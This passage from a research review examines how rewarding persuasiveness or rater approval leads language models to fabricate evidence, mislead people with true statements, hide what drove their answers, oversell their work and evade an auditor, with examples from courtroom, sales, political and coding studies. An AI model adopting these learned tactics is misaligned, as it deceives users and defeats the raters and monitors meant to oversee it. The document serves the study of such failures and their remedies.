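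The much smaller gain for commercial models, whose average effect was already 9.8 points, combines two experiments. Selection made no measurable difference in one and added 0.80 points in the other, which used 20 candidates per reply and a partly different set of models. These figures may understate what a persuasiveness score can do, because each conversation had a fixed strategy, such as storytelling or giving evidence, and the reward model could only choose among replies that followed it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that the reward model would have done better if it could also have chosen the strategy.

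Accuracy fell much more between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed in training, so this comparison can't show whether rewarding persuasiveness contributed to the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. The best combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations using these combinations contained 22.5 checkable claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

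All of these effects were measured straight after the conversation, and much of the change fades. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A reward based on what people believe immediately after reading counts the whole initial change, most of which will disappear.

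These figures are for conversations, whereas many explanations are single texts. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, 3.6 points less than a conversation with the same model did.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

False claims might persuade people better than true ones, so a developer would have to give up some persuasiveness to make a model more accurate. Alternatively, the false claims might only be a side effect of what makes the model persuasive, and a developer could then remove them without losing much persuasiveness.

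The 2025 results mostly support the second explanation, and the habit seems to be making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, and the most effective one told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give information raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25 and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. A model may run out of facts it knows well when it has to produce that many.

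Two further results suggest that false claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make it more persuasive. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, across all the conditions in their experiments, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

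The fabrication test is weak evidence because the instruction made only about one additional claim in 40 inaccurate. The test therefore can't show what would happen if a model invented evidence freely.

The comparison across conditions is more informative, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If false claims have no extra effect once the total number of claims is fixed, adding a false claim still persuades as much as adding a true one. Suppose a model knows ten true facts that support its side and can invent ten false claims. If each claim moves opinion by 0.30 points, the invented ones add another 3 points. Optimisation can therefore favour false claims that are no more persuasive than true ones, if the model can produce them more easily.

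This would also explain why telling GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them. Plenty of facts support each side of most political issues, but few support a false theory.

Readers do little to discourage false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

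Those experiments also provide the best evidence that quantity matters. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by half as much.

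However, the limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Practising against the AI led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation but did not make them significantly more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, though, the expected gain was only about half a point, too small for that experiment to detect.

The same arithmetic suggests that the 2025 reward model selected for more than the number of claims. With it, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. The 0.30 rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to selection. If it does, most of the gain came from something else about the chosen replies, such as which claims they made or how they presented them.

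### A prosecutor trained on a simulated juror

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues reported what happened when they trained the policy itself, using their courtroom game based on Old Bailey trials. They trained on 1,121 cases and tested on 100 others. The policy, either Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 8B, played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence. It made three arguments of about 500 words each. After each one, a larger model, Qwen3.5 35B, played the juror and stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

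$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third argument, and $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.8 earns 0.7 plus the format bonus. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward did not depend on whether it was.

Wei and colleagues trained the policy for 100 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. They used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which was evidently too weak to keep the policy close to its starting behaviour.

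The experiment used two kinds of juror, a neutral one whose belief started at 0.5 and a stubborn one whose belief started at 0.1. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The prosecutors fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. The number of different misaligned strategies per game also rose by more than 25%.

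The trained 4B model invented the surveillance video mentioned earlier when discussing the trial of two men accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor, Charles Henley. It told the juror that the video came from a pub, and that someone had found a handwritten note in the back room. The note was not in the evidence either. The model also said that the bag was hidden in a room that only one of the defendants could enter, but the key was on the outside of the door, and a witness had testified that she had carried the bag herself.

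After training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabricated claim, compared with 73% of games with the neutral juror. Wei and colleagues had told the stubborn juror to discount vague or circumstantial points and to wait for "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof of guilt". If the real evidence fell short, the prosecutor could meet that standard only by inventing specific evidence. A sceptical reader who can't check the facts may therefore encourage fabrication.

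One model served as both the juror and the auditor that looked for misaligned strategies. Only the auditor could read the list of evidence, so the model could catch a fabrication as auditor that it had accepted as juror. But if training taught the prosecutor to exploit the model's blind spots, the auditor may have had the same ones, and the true number of fabrications could be higher than reported. The human check of 30 games does not rule this out, because those games came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. None came from the models trained on belief shift alone, whose fabrications multiplied.

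### Which strategies the reward favoured

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which strategies persuaded the juror. The prosecutor's prompt varied between games, and some prompts told it to use a single strategy. Because some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some prompts produce more persuasive arguments whatever the strategy, the researchers removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt. They then calculated the correlation between each strategy and the juror's final belief.

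Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with higher belief, and training increased these three the most. But logical appeals, anchoring and other aligned strategies also correlated with higher belief, so the prosecutor did not have to lie to win.

These correlations describe one simulated juror and may not hold for people. For example, belief coercion includes lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a juror played by a language model may obey a demand that would only irritate a person.

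### Whether the models recognised their own fabrications

Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, where a model invents a claim knowing that nothing in the evidence supports it, from hallucination, where it fails to notice that the claim has no support. To tell the two apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model, at each of the same three stages, whether each claim was true of the case. They asked both directly, with only the case and the evidence, and in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupts the prosecutor and requires a truthful answer.

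The fabrication counts probably contain some mistakes. In the case of Francis Smith, who was tried for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, the auditor counted the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Wei and colleagues had instructed the auditor not to count statements about what did not happen as fabrications.

The tests produced three results:

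- Models found fabrications from late in training easier to recognise than early ones, which suggests that the inventions had become more blatant.
- Models from late in training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications.
- Models made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from both deception and hallucination. The evidence for hallucination is limited because a model that calls its own invention true may not believe it. Training had rewarded these models for defending their story, so they might keep defending it when questioned, especially during the trial. But they also became worse at recognising fabrications when asked directly outside the trial, and a real loss of that ability explains this better.

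Wei and colleagues also trained models to detect fabrications, but these models used misaligned strategies about as often as before, so being better at recognising fabrications would not necessarily have helped. The more practical lesson for developers is that asking a policy to check its own claims may become less reliable as training continues.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

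*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a milder kind of optimisation on shorter texts. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models worked from a real product description, biography or article and were told to stay truthful. They wrote two versions of each message, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, voted for the better one.

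El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict the voters' comments, and this usually won more votes. They tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to flag messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. The table shows the results of the second method. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

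| Task and harm | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
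| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known result from this work is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures describe Qwen's social media posts, where the share flagged as containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama also won more votes after training, but its disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

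Two other well-known pairs of figures combine different training runs. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both for Llama but from different training methods. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. In most of the correctly matched results, persuasiveness and dishonesty still rose together, but not in a fixed proportion. Qwen's sales pitches, for example, became more misleading but won almost no extra votes.

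The smallest changes also rest on very few messages. In sales, for example, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 13. El and Zou averaged three runs of the detector, which reduces detector error but does not show whether repeating the training would have the same effect.

A repeat of the experiment used simulated voters who had only demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The gains in votes were as large or larger on average, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, which had risen with the first set of voters, fell slightly. So the harm that training produces depends partly on who the simulated readers are.

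Some of the inventions were small. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After training on winning pitches, the model wrote of "high-quality materials", and after training on the comments as well, it wrote of soft, flexible silicone. The product description never mentioned silicone, so the model had invented a specific detail, as in the courtroom example.

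El and Zou also tested their sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%. This is good evidence that a small gain with simulated readers can carry over to real ones, but it does not show that the pitches people preferred were the misleading ones.

### Why the courtroom effects are so much larger

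| | Political conversations | Sales, elections and social media | Courtroom game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Best of 12 replies | One round of training on the better of two messages | 100 steps of reinforcement learning |
| Readers in the test | People | Simulated, with the same model as in training | Simulated, with the same model as in training |
| Gain in persuasion | Opinion shift up from 7.3 to 9.6 points | 50.5% to 57.5% of contests won | Belief shift up from 37 or 49 points to 86 |
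| Change in false claims | Share of inaccurate claims up 2.2 points | Share of flagged messages between 2.3 points lower and 3.1 higher | From about 1 to more than 6 per game |

The measures differ, but the results for the political conversations can be roughly converted into false claims per conversation. The average conversation in that study had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Adding 1.15 claims and raising the inaccurate share by 2.2 percentage points would produce about one extra false claim in every three conversations. The courtroom training produced about five extra fabrications per game.

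Simulated readers can't be the whole explanation, because El and Zou used them and also found changes that were small in absolute terms. The amount of optimisation probably matters more. El and Zou's models learned from a single round of choices between two messages, and selection did not change the Llama models at all. The prosecutor, by contrast, had 100 training steps to build on whatever worked.

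The courtroom game also gives a model few honest ways to become more persuasive. In a political conversation, a model can make more claims by looking for more true ones. But the prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and about 1,500 words to fill, and the auditor counts any specific new fact as a fabrication. If specific claims persuade, training has to make the prosecutor either use the same evidence better or invent more. Most explanations fall between these two settings, because a model has plenty of true material to add when explaining a well-known fact but very little when explaining a wrong answer.

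The juror was also unusually easy to deceive. Wei and colleagues told it that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, whereas a human juror would surely have questioned surveillance video from a pub in the Victorian or Edwardian era. It also had no other source of information and no earlier opinion about the defendant. The people in the political study had held their opinions for years and could doubt anything the model said.

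Finally, the prosecutor was trained against the same juror model that later judged it, so it could learn that model's particular weaknesses. The people who talked to the Llama models were new, so a reply that exploited an error in the reward model without being persuasive would not have persuaded them. Part of the prosecutor's jump from 0.49 to 0.86 may therefore be overoptimisation, and that part would shrink or disappear with a different reader.

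The political study is thus better evidence of how much a persuasiveness score changes people's minds, and the courtroom game of what a policy may learn with longer training. None of the three studies trained a policy with reinforcement learning and then measured people's beliefs. Meta's trial on Facebook tested such a policy on real users, but it measured clicks.

The trained models would still write fabrications even if people were much harder to persuade than the simulated juror. Wei and colleagues tested their prosecutor models on two tasks not used in training: persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to change their diet. The models invented substantially more facts on these tasks than they had before training, and the 8B model invented more than twice as many.

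## Reward models meant for quality that also reward persuasiveness

In the courtroom game, the prosecutor earned its reward by changing a juror's belief. Most developers do not intend to reward persuasion, but they may do so if their raters approve convincing answers they cannot check.

### Approval as a mixture

Suppose a rater manages to check an answer with probability $w$, and then approves it only if it is right. A rater who cannot check it approves it with probability $k$, which measures how convincing it is. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the chance of approval is

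$$A = w\,c + (1-w)\,k.$$

When $w$ is 1, approval measures correctness. When $w$ is 0, approval is a persuasiveness score, whatever question the developer asked.

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer with a convincingness of 0.4. It could learn to find the right answer, or it could keep the wrong one and learn to write it up in a way that raises its convincingness to 0.8.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer, equally convincing | Wrong answer, written up better |
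|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check ($w = 0.9$) | 4% approve | 94% | 8% |
| Hard to check ($w = 0.2$) | 32% approve | 52% | 64% |

Training would favour the right answer by a wide margin on the easy task, but on the hard one, better writing raises the reward more than being right does. If the problem is also too hard for the policy to solve, the policy can improve only by writing better.

A policy can also get more approval by making its mistakes harder to check. If $w$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, approval of the wrong answer rises from 8% to 24%, while approval of an equally convincing right answer falls from 88% to 64%. Obscure writing therefore increases approval for a policy that is usually wrong and reduces it for one that is usually right.

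The formula treats convincingness as unrelated to correctness. If right answers are easier to argue for, $k$ is higher for them and training on approval is safer. A reward model may also be able to check less than its raters could. If the raters consulted a document that the reward model never receives, the model can learn what approved answers tend to look like, but it can't compare a new answer with the document.

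### Raters with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on people. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

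The question-answering model was trained against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated student raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

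People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
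| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't making less effort.

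The models seem to have become more convincing and harder to check. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented quotations and economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic. One passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout made the error easy to find.

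When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What a reanalysis changed

A critique on the ICLR 2026 blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of this result to flaws in the set-up. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll had planned to build on the original work, but noticed that their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

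The cause was in the code, which cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage. In the formula, $w$ was close to zero for the reward model and the policy could rarely change $c$, so training could improve little except $k$.

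Fluri and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy did not rise in the original experiment, but perhaps not why it fell slightly.

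Wen replied that human judges in earlier work had not read the whole passage either. Fluri and colleagues responded that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper does not mention the restriction.

The human results still hold, but they support a narrower conclusion. Wen and colleagues trained models against a scorer that could not check their answers, and those models then misled people who could check them. Unlike the experiments on sales pitches, politics and the courtroom, this directly tests, with real readers, what a persuasiveness score does under reinforcement learning. It is no longer good evidence that ordinary preference training has the same effect, because a competent developer would give both models the text.

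The programming result is in between. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat that experiment or the one with the task-specific reward.

They also did not ask people to judge the corrected model's answers, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes became more convincing. Suppose the mistakes did, by as much as in the original experiment. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and raters would accept 24 of those. After training, 28 would be wrong, and raters would accept 20. Readers would be misled slightly less often, but each remaining mistake would be much harder to catch.

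Fluri and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in recent models: they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. We would expect this pattern from a reward that mixes quality with persuasiveness, because raters find these tasks hardest to check. But the essay describes one researcher's experience and does not identify the cause.

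### Explanations that hide what drove the answer

A rater who can check an answer may still be unable to check how the model reached it. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B two sets of problems that contained a forbidden cue. In one set, the prompt included the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession.

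The reward model's scores created an incentive to hide use of the solution. When the prompt included the instruction not to use it, the reward model marked down correct maths answers that mentioned using it, but still gave high scores to correct answers that did not. It read only the text, so it could not distinguish a model that had followed the instruction from one that had copied the solution without mentioning it.

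Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical pronouns from 56.9% to 73.1%. Admissions of relying on a stereotype rose less, from 22.9% to 32.6%. In maths, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3% while admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Most of the gain in maths probably came from picking better work rather than from more copying, because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 17.0 to 15.1 points.

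Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the best of ten responses to each prompt over the worst, as judged by the reward model. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present and the explanation did not mention that the model used the cue.

Their remedy gives the reward model the information it lacks. They run each prompt again with the cue removed. If the answer changes, the cue probably influenced it, so they add a sentence saying so to the original response before the reward model scores it. A response that used the cue without mentioning it then no longer benefits from the omission. One version adds the sentence whenever the answer changes. A stricter version adds it only if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer with the cue and a different one without it.

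The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the researchers took the majority of 16 responses to each prompt.

| Training | Maths, 8B reward model | Maths, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 35.8% | 39.0% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| Admission after any change | 33.5% | 34.6% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
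| Admission under the stricter rule | 29.9% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 15.2% |

Ordinary training made explanations less faithful in three of the four cases, and the larger reward model reduced faithfulness more than the smaller one did. The remedy reduced unfaithful explanations in all four, though in maths they remained more common than before training. When results from the model's single most likely response are included, the remedy helped in 14 of 16 comparisons, and both exceptions were in maths with the larger reward model.

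The remedy also worked with best-of-n selection. In maths, the stricter version closed 39% of the gap between having the cue and not having it, and the looser version closed 9%. In the pronoun task, they closed 65% and 25%.

In these controlled settings, the researchers knew what to remove from the prompt. A developer who doesn't know which part of a prompt might improperly influence the answer would have to test many parts, with another run for each. Still, the result shows that a scorer can penalise hidden influences if it is given evidence from outside the explanation.

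### Claims that stop following beliefs

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on approval mostly keep accurate beliefs but stop reporting them, rather than coming to believe their own convincing answers. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that aims to influence people without regard for whether it is true.

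Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices, while the assistant may have a table of features. For the cheapest product, the researchers marked the feature in the table as present, marked it as absent, or left it blank. They then compared Llama 3 8B before and after training it for immediate customer satisfaction.

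| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before training the table supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature. After training it supported 39%, barely more than the 33% it would support if the assistant claimed the feature every time. Yet more than 80% of responses now received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

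To find out what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and read the probability it gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index compares this belief, $p$, with the claim the model makes, $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\text{corr}(p, y)|.$$

A model scores near 0 on the index if it always says what it believes or always says the opposite, because both require keeping track of the truth. A score near 1 means the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285 but left the beliefs largely intact. In the courtroom game, training also made models worse at recognising their own inventions. The results perhaps differ because the shop assistant could read the correct answer in its table.

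The assistant also misled customers more often with true statements, as with the real plane crashes described earlier. This is called paltering, and it increased more than any other type of response when another model sorted the assistant's responses. The loss to customers associated with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four types studied. The frequencies are rough because people who tried to identify the same types agreed with one another only slightly.

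In this shop, customers rated the assistant before they could learn what they had bought, so $w$ was close to zero. Tests suggest that the same trained models also used more misleading language outside the shop. On questions to a wide range of AI assistants, each type became about 8 to 10 points more common, a much smaller rise than in the shop.

### High ratings for harmful advice

Misled customers could still give low ratings if they sensed that something was wrong. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

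The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden aim, written into its prompt as a score: 100 points if the person ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad one, and nothing for the best. A third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

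Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the journal article, reports that the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, overstates this by saying people chose badly five to eight times "more often". If 20% of people would have preferred a worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 56%.

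The table combines helpfulness ratings from the journal version with the earlier version's count of people who said, unprompted, that the adviser might have a motive of its own.

| Adviser | Called it helpful, financial | Called it helpful, emotional | Mentioned a motive, financial | Mentioned a motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
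| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Most people called all three advisers helpful, but a reward model learns from differences between ratings. The neutral adviser scored highest in both columns, so a reward model trained on these ratings would still prefer it. For emotional decisions, though, it led the adviser with a plain hidden aim by less than one point, which is far too little to discourage harmful advice that had any other advantage.

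The tactics lowered the ratings without reliably increasing the harm, so training on such ratings would discourage recognisable tactics much more than the hidden aim. The decisions were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues instructed the advisers to mislead rather than training them on ratings. The experiment therefore shows how little the ratings would penalise manipulation, but it doesn't show that training on them would produce it.

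### Whether better raters would solve the problem

A developer could try to raise $w$ by hiring experts. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 225 physicians on cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two secret instructions, one to steer them toward correct options and one to steer them toward harmful ones. Under the first instruction, 2% of their decisions were harmful, compared with 49% under the second. Clinical experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second instruction, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. They knew enough to judge the cases, so expertise alone evidently does not ensure that a rater checks.

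A model used as the rater can be swayed by persuasive language. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive remarks to incorrect maths solutions and left the maths unchanged. All 14 model judges raised their marks in at least some cases, by up to 8% on average. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant, and telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped only partly. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, often lowered its marks instead. But these problems had definite answers, so a judge could in principle have worked out the solution and ignored everything else.

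*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied decisions with no single right answer to check against. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. At each of several decision points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the specialists followed it 86% of the time on analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. If a developer had trained a reward model on these choices as labels for the better analysis, the labels would mostly have reflected which option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

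## Ways to reward explanations that inform

Developers who want explanations to inform readers can restrict how a model persuades or change what it is rewarded for. The first option is the smaller change because it keeps the persuasiveness score.

### Penalising bad methods

Wei and colleagues compared several restrictions in their courtroom game, using the stubborn juror. The easiest to apply was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried adding clean examples. For these, they had a model play the prosecutor in 200 cases, kept the 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy, and then trained the prosecutor to imitate them. The table shows how much each measure reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before reinforcement learning began.

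| Measure | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and clean examples from GPT-5.4 mini | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These gains faded once the models trained on belief shift, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4 mini still behaved somewhat better than the rest. In some games, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them in its argument, so the problem was not ignorance of the rules.

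A penalty in the reward lasted longer. Wei and colleagues changed the reward to

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the auditor finds misaligned strategy $k$ anywhere in the game and 0 if it does not. The other terms are the juror's change in belief and the format bonus, as before. If the auditor always catches a strategy, using it pays only when it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

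| Model and starting point | Misaligned strategies per game | Juror's belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, guidance | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, guidance | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, guidance and GPT-5.4 mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8B, guidance and GPT-5.4 mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The effect of the clean examples faded when they were used alone, but they improved both results when combined with the penalty, probably because they gave the model honest techniques to build on. Persuasion was still much lower than with training on belief shift alone, which had raised it by about 75% for the 4B model and 130% for the 8B model, though from a prompt without guidance.

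Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's conclusion. Distortive strategies, such as inventing evidence, were harder to remove. One possible reason is that a prosecutor can drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" and lose little persuasive force, but in a weak case it has no honest substitute for invented evidence. The penalty also counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabrication would fix this.

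Models trained to detect fabrications still used misaligned strategies about as often. They became almost perfect at detection, even though the practice set included reworded real evidence and real evidence with one detail changed. Models trained with the penalty behaved better but did not become significantly better at detection.

All the results depend on the auditor, which was the same model as the juror. Because the auditor now also imposed the penalty, a prosecutor that learned to hide its fabrications from the auditor would have received more reward and also looked more honest. Suppose a fabrication raises the juror's belief by 0.2. A certain penalty of 0.3 would outweigh that gain, but if the auditor misses half of such fabrications, the expected penalty is 0.15 and the prosecutor gains 0.05 on average.

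The human check described earlier offers some reassurance because it included models trained with the penalty, although for 100 steps rather than 200. For the six most common strategies, reviewers agreed with the auditor 91% of the time (kappa 0.78). The trade-offs were also similar when a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, served as the juror. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one juror, but it does not test the auditor. Repeating the measurement with an auditor that had no part in training would test that.

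Even a perfect auditor would check only the prosecutor's methods, so a prosecutor that used permitted strategies would still receive the same reward for convicting an innocent defendant as for convicting a guilty one.

### Paying for the reader's accuracy

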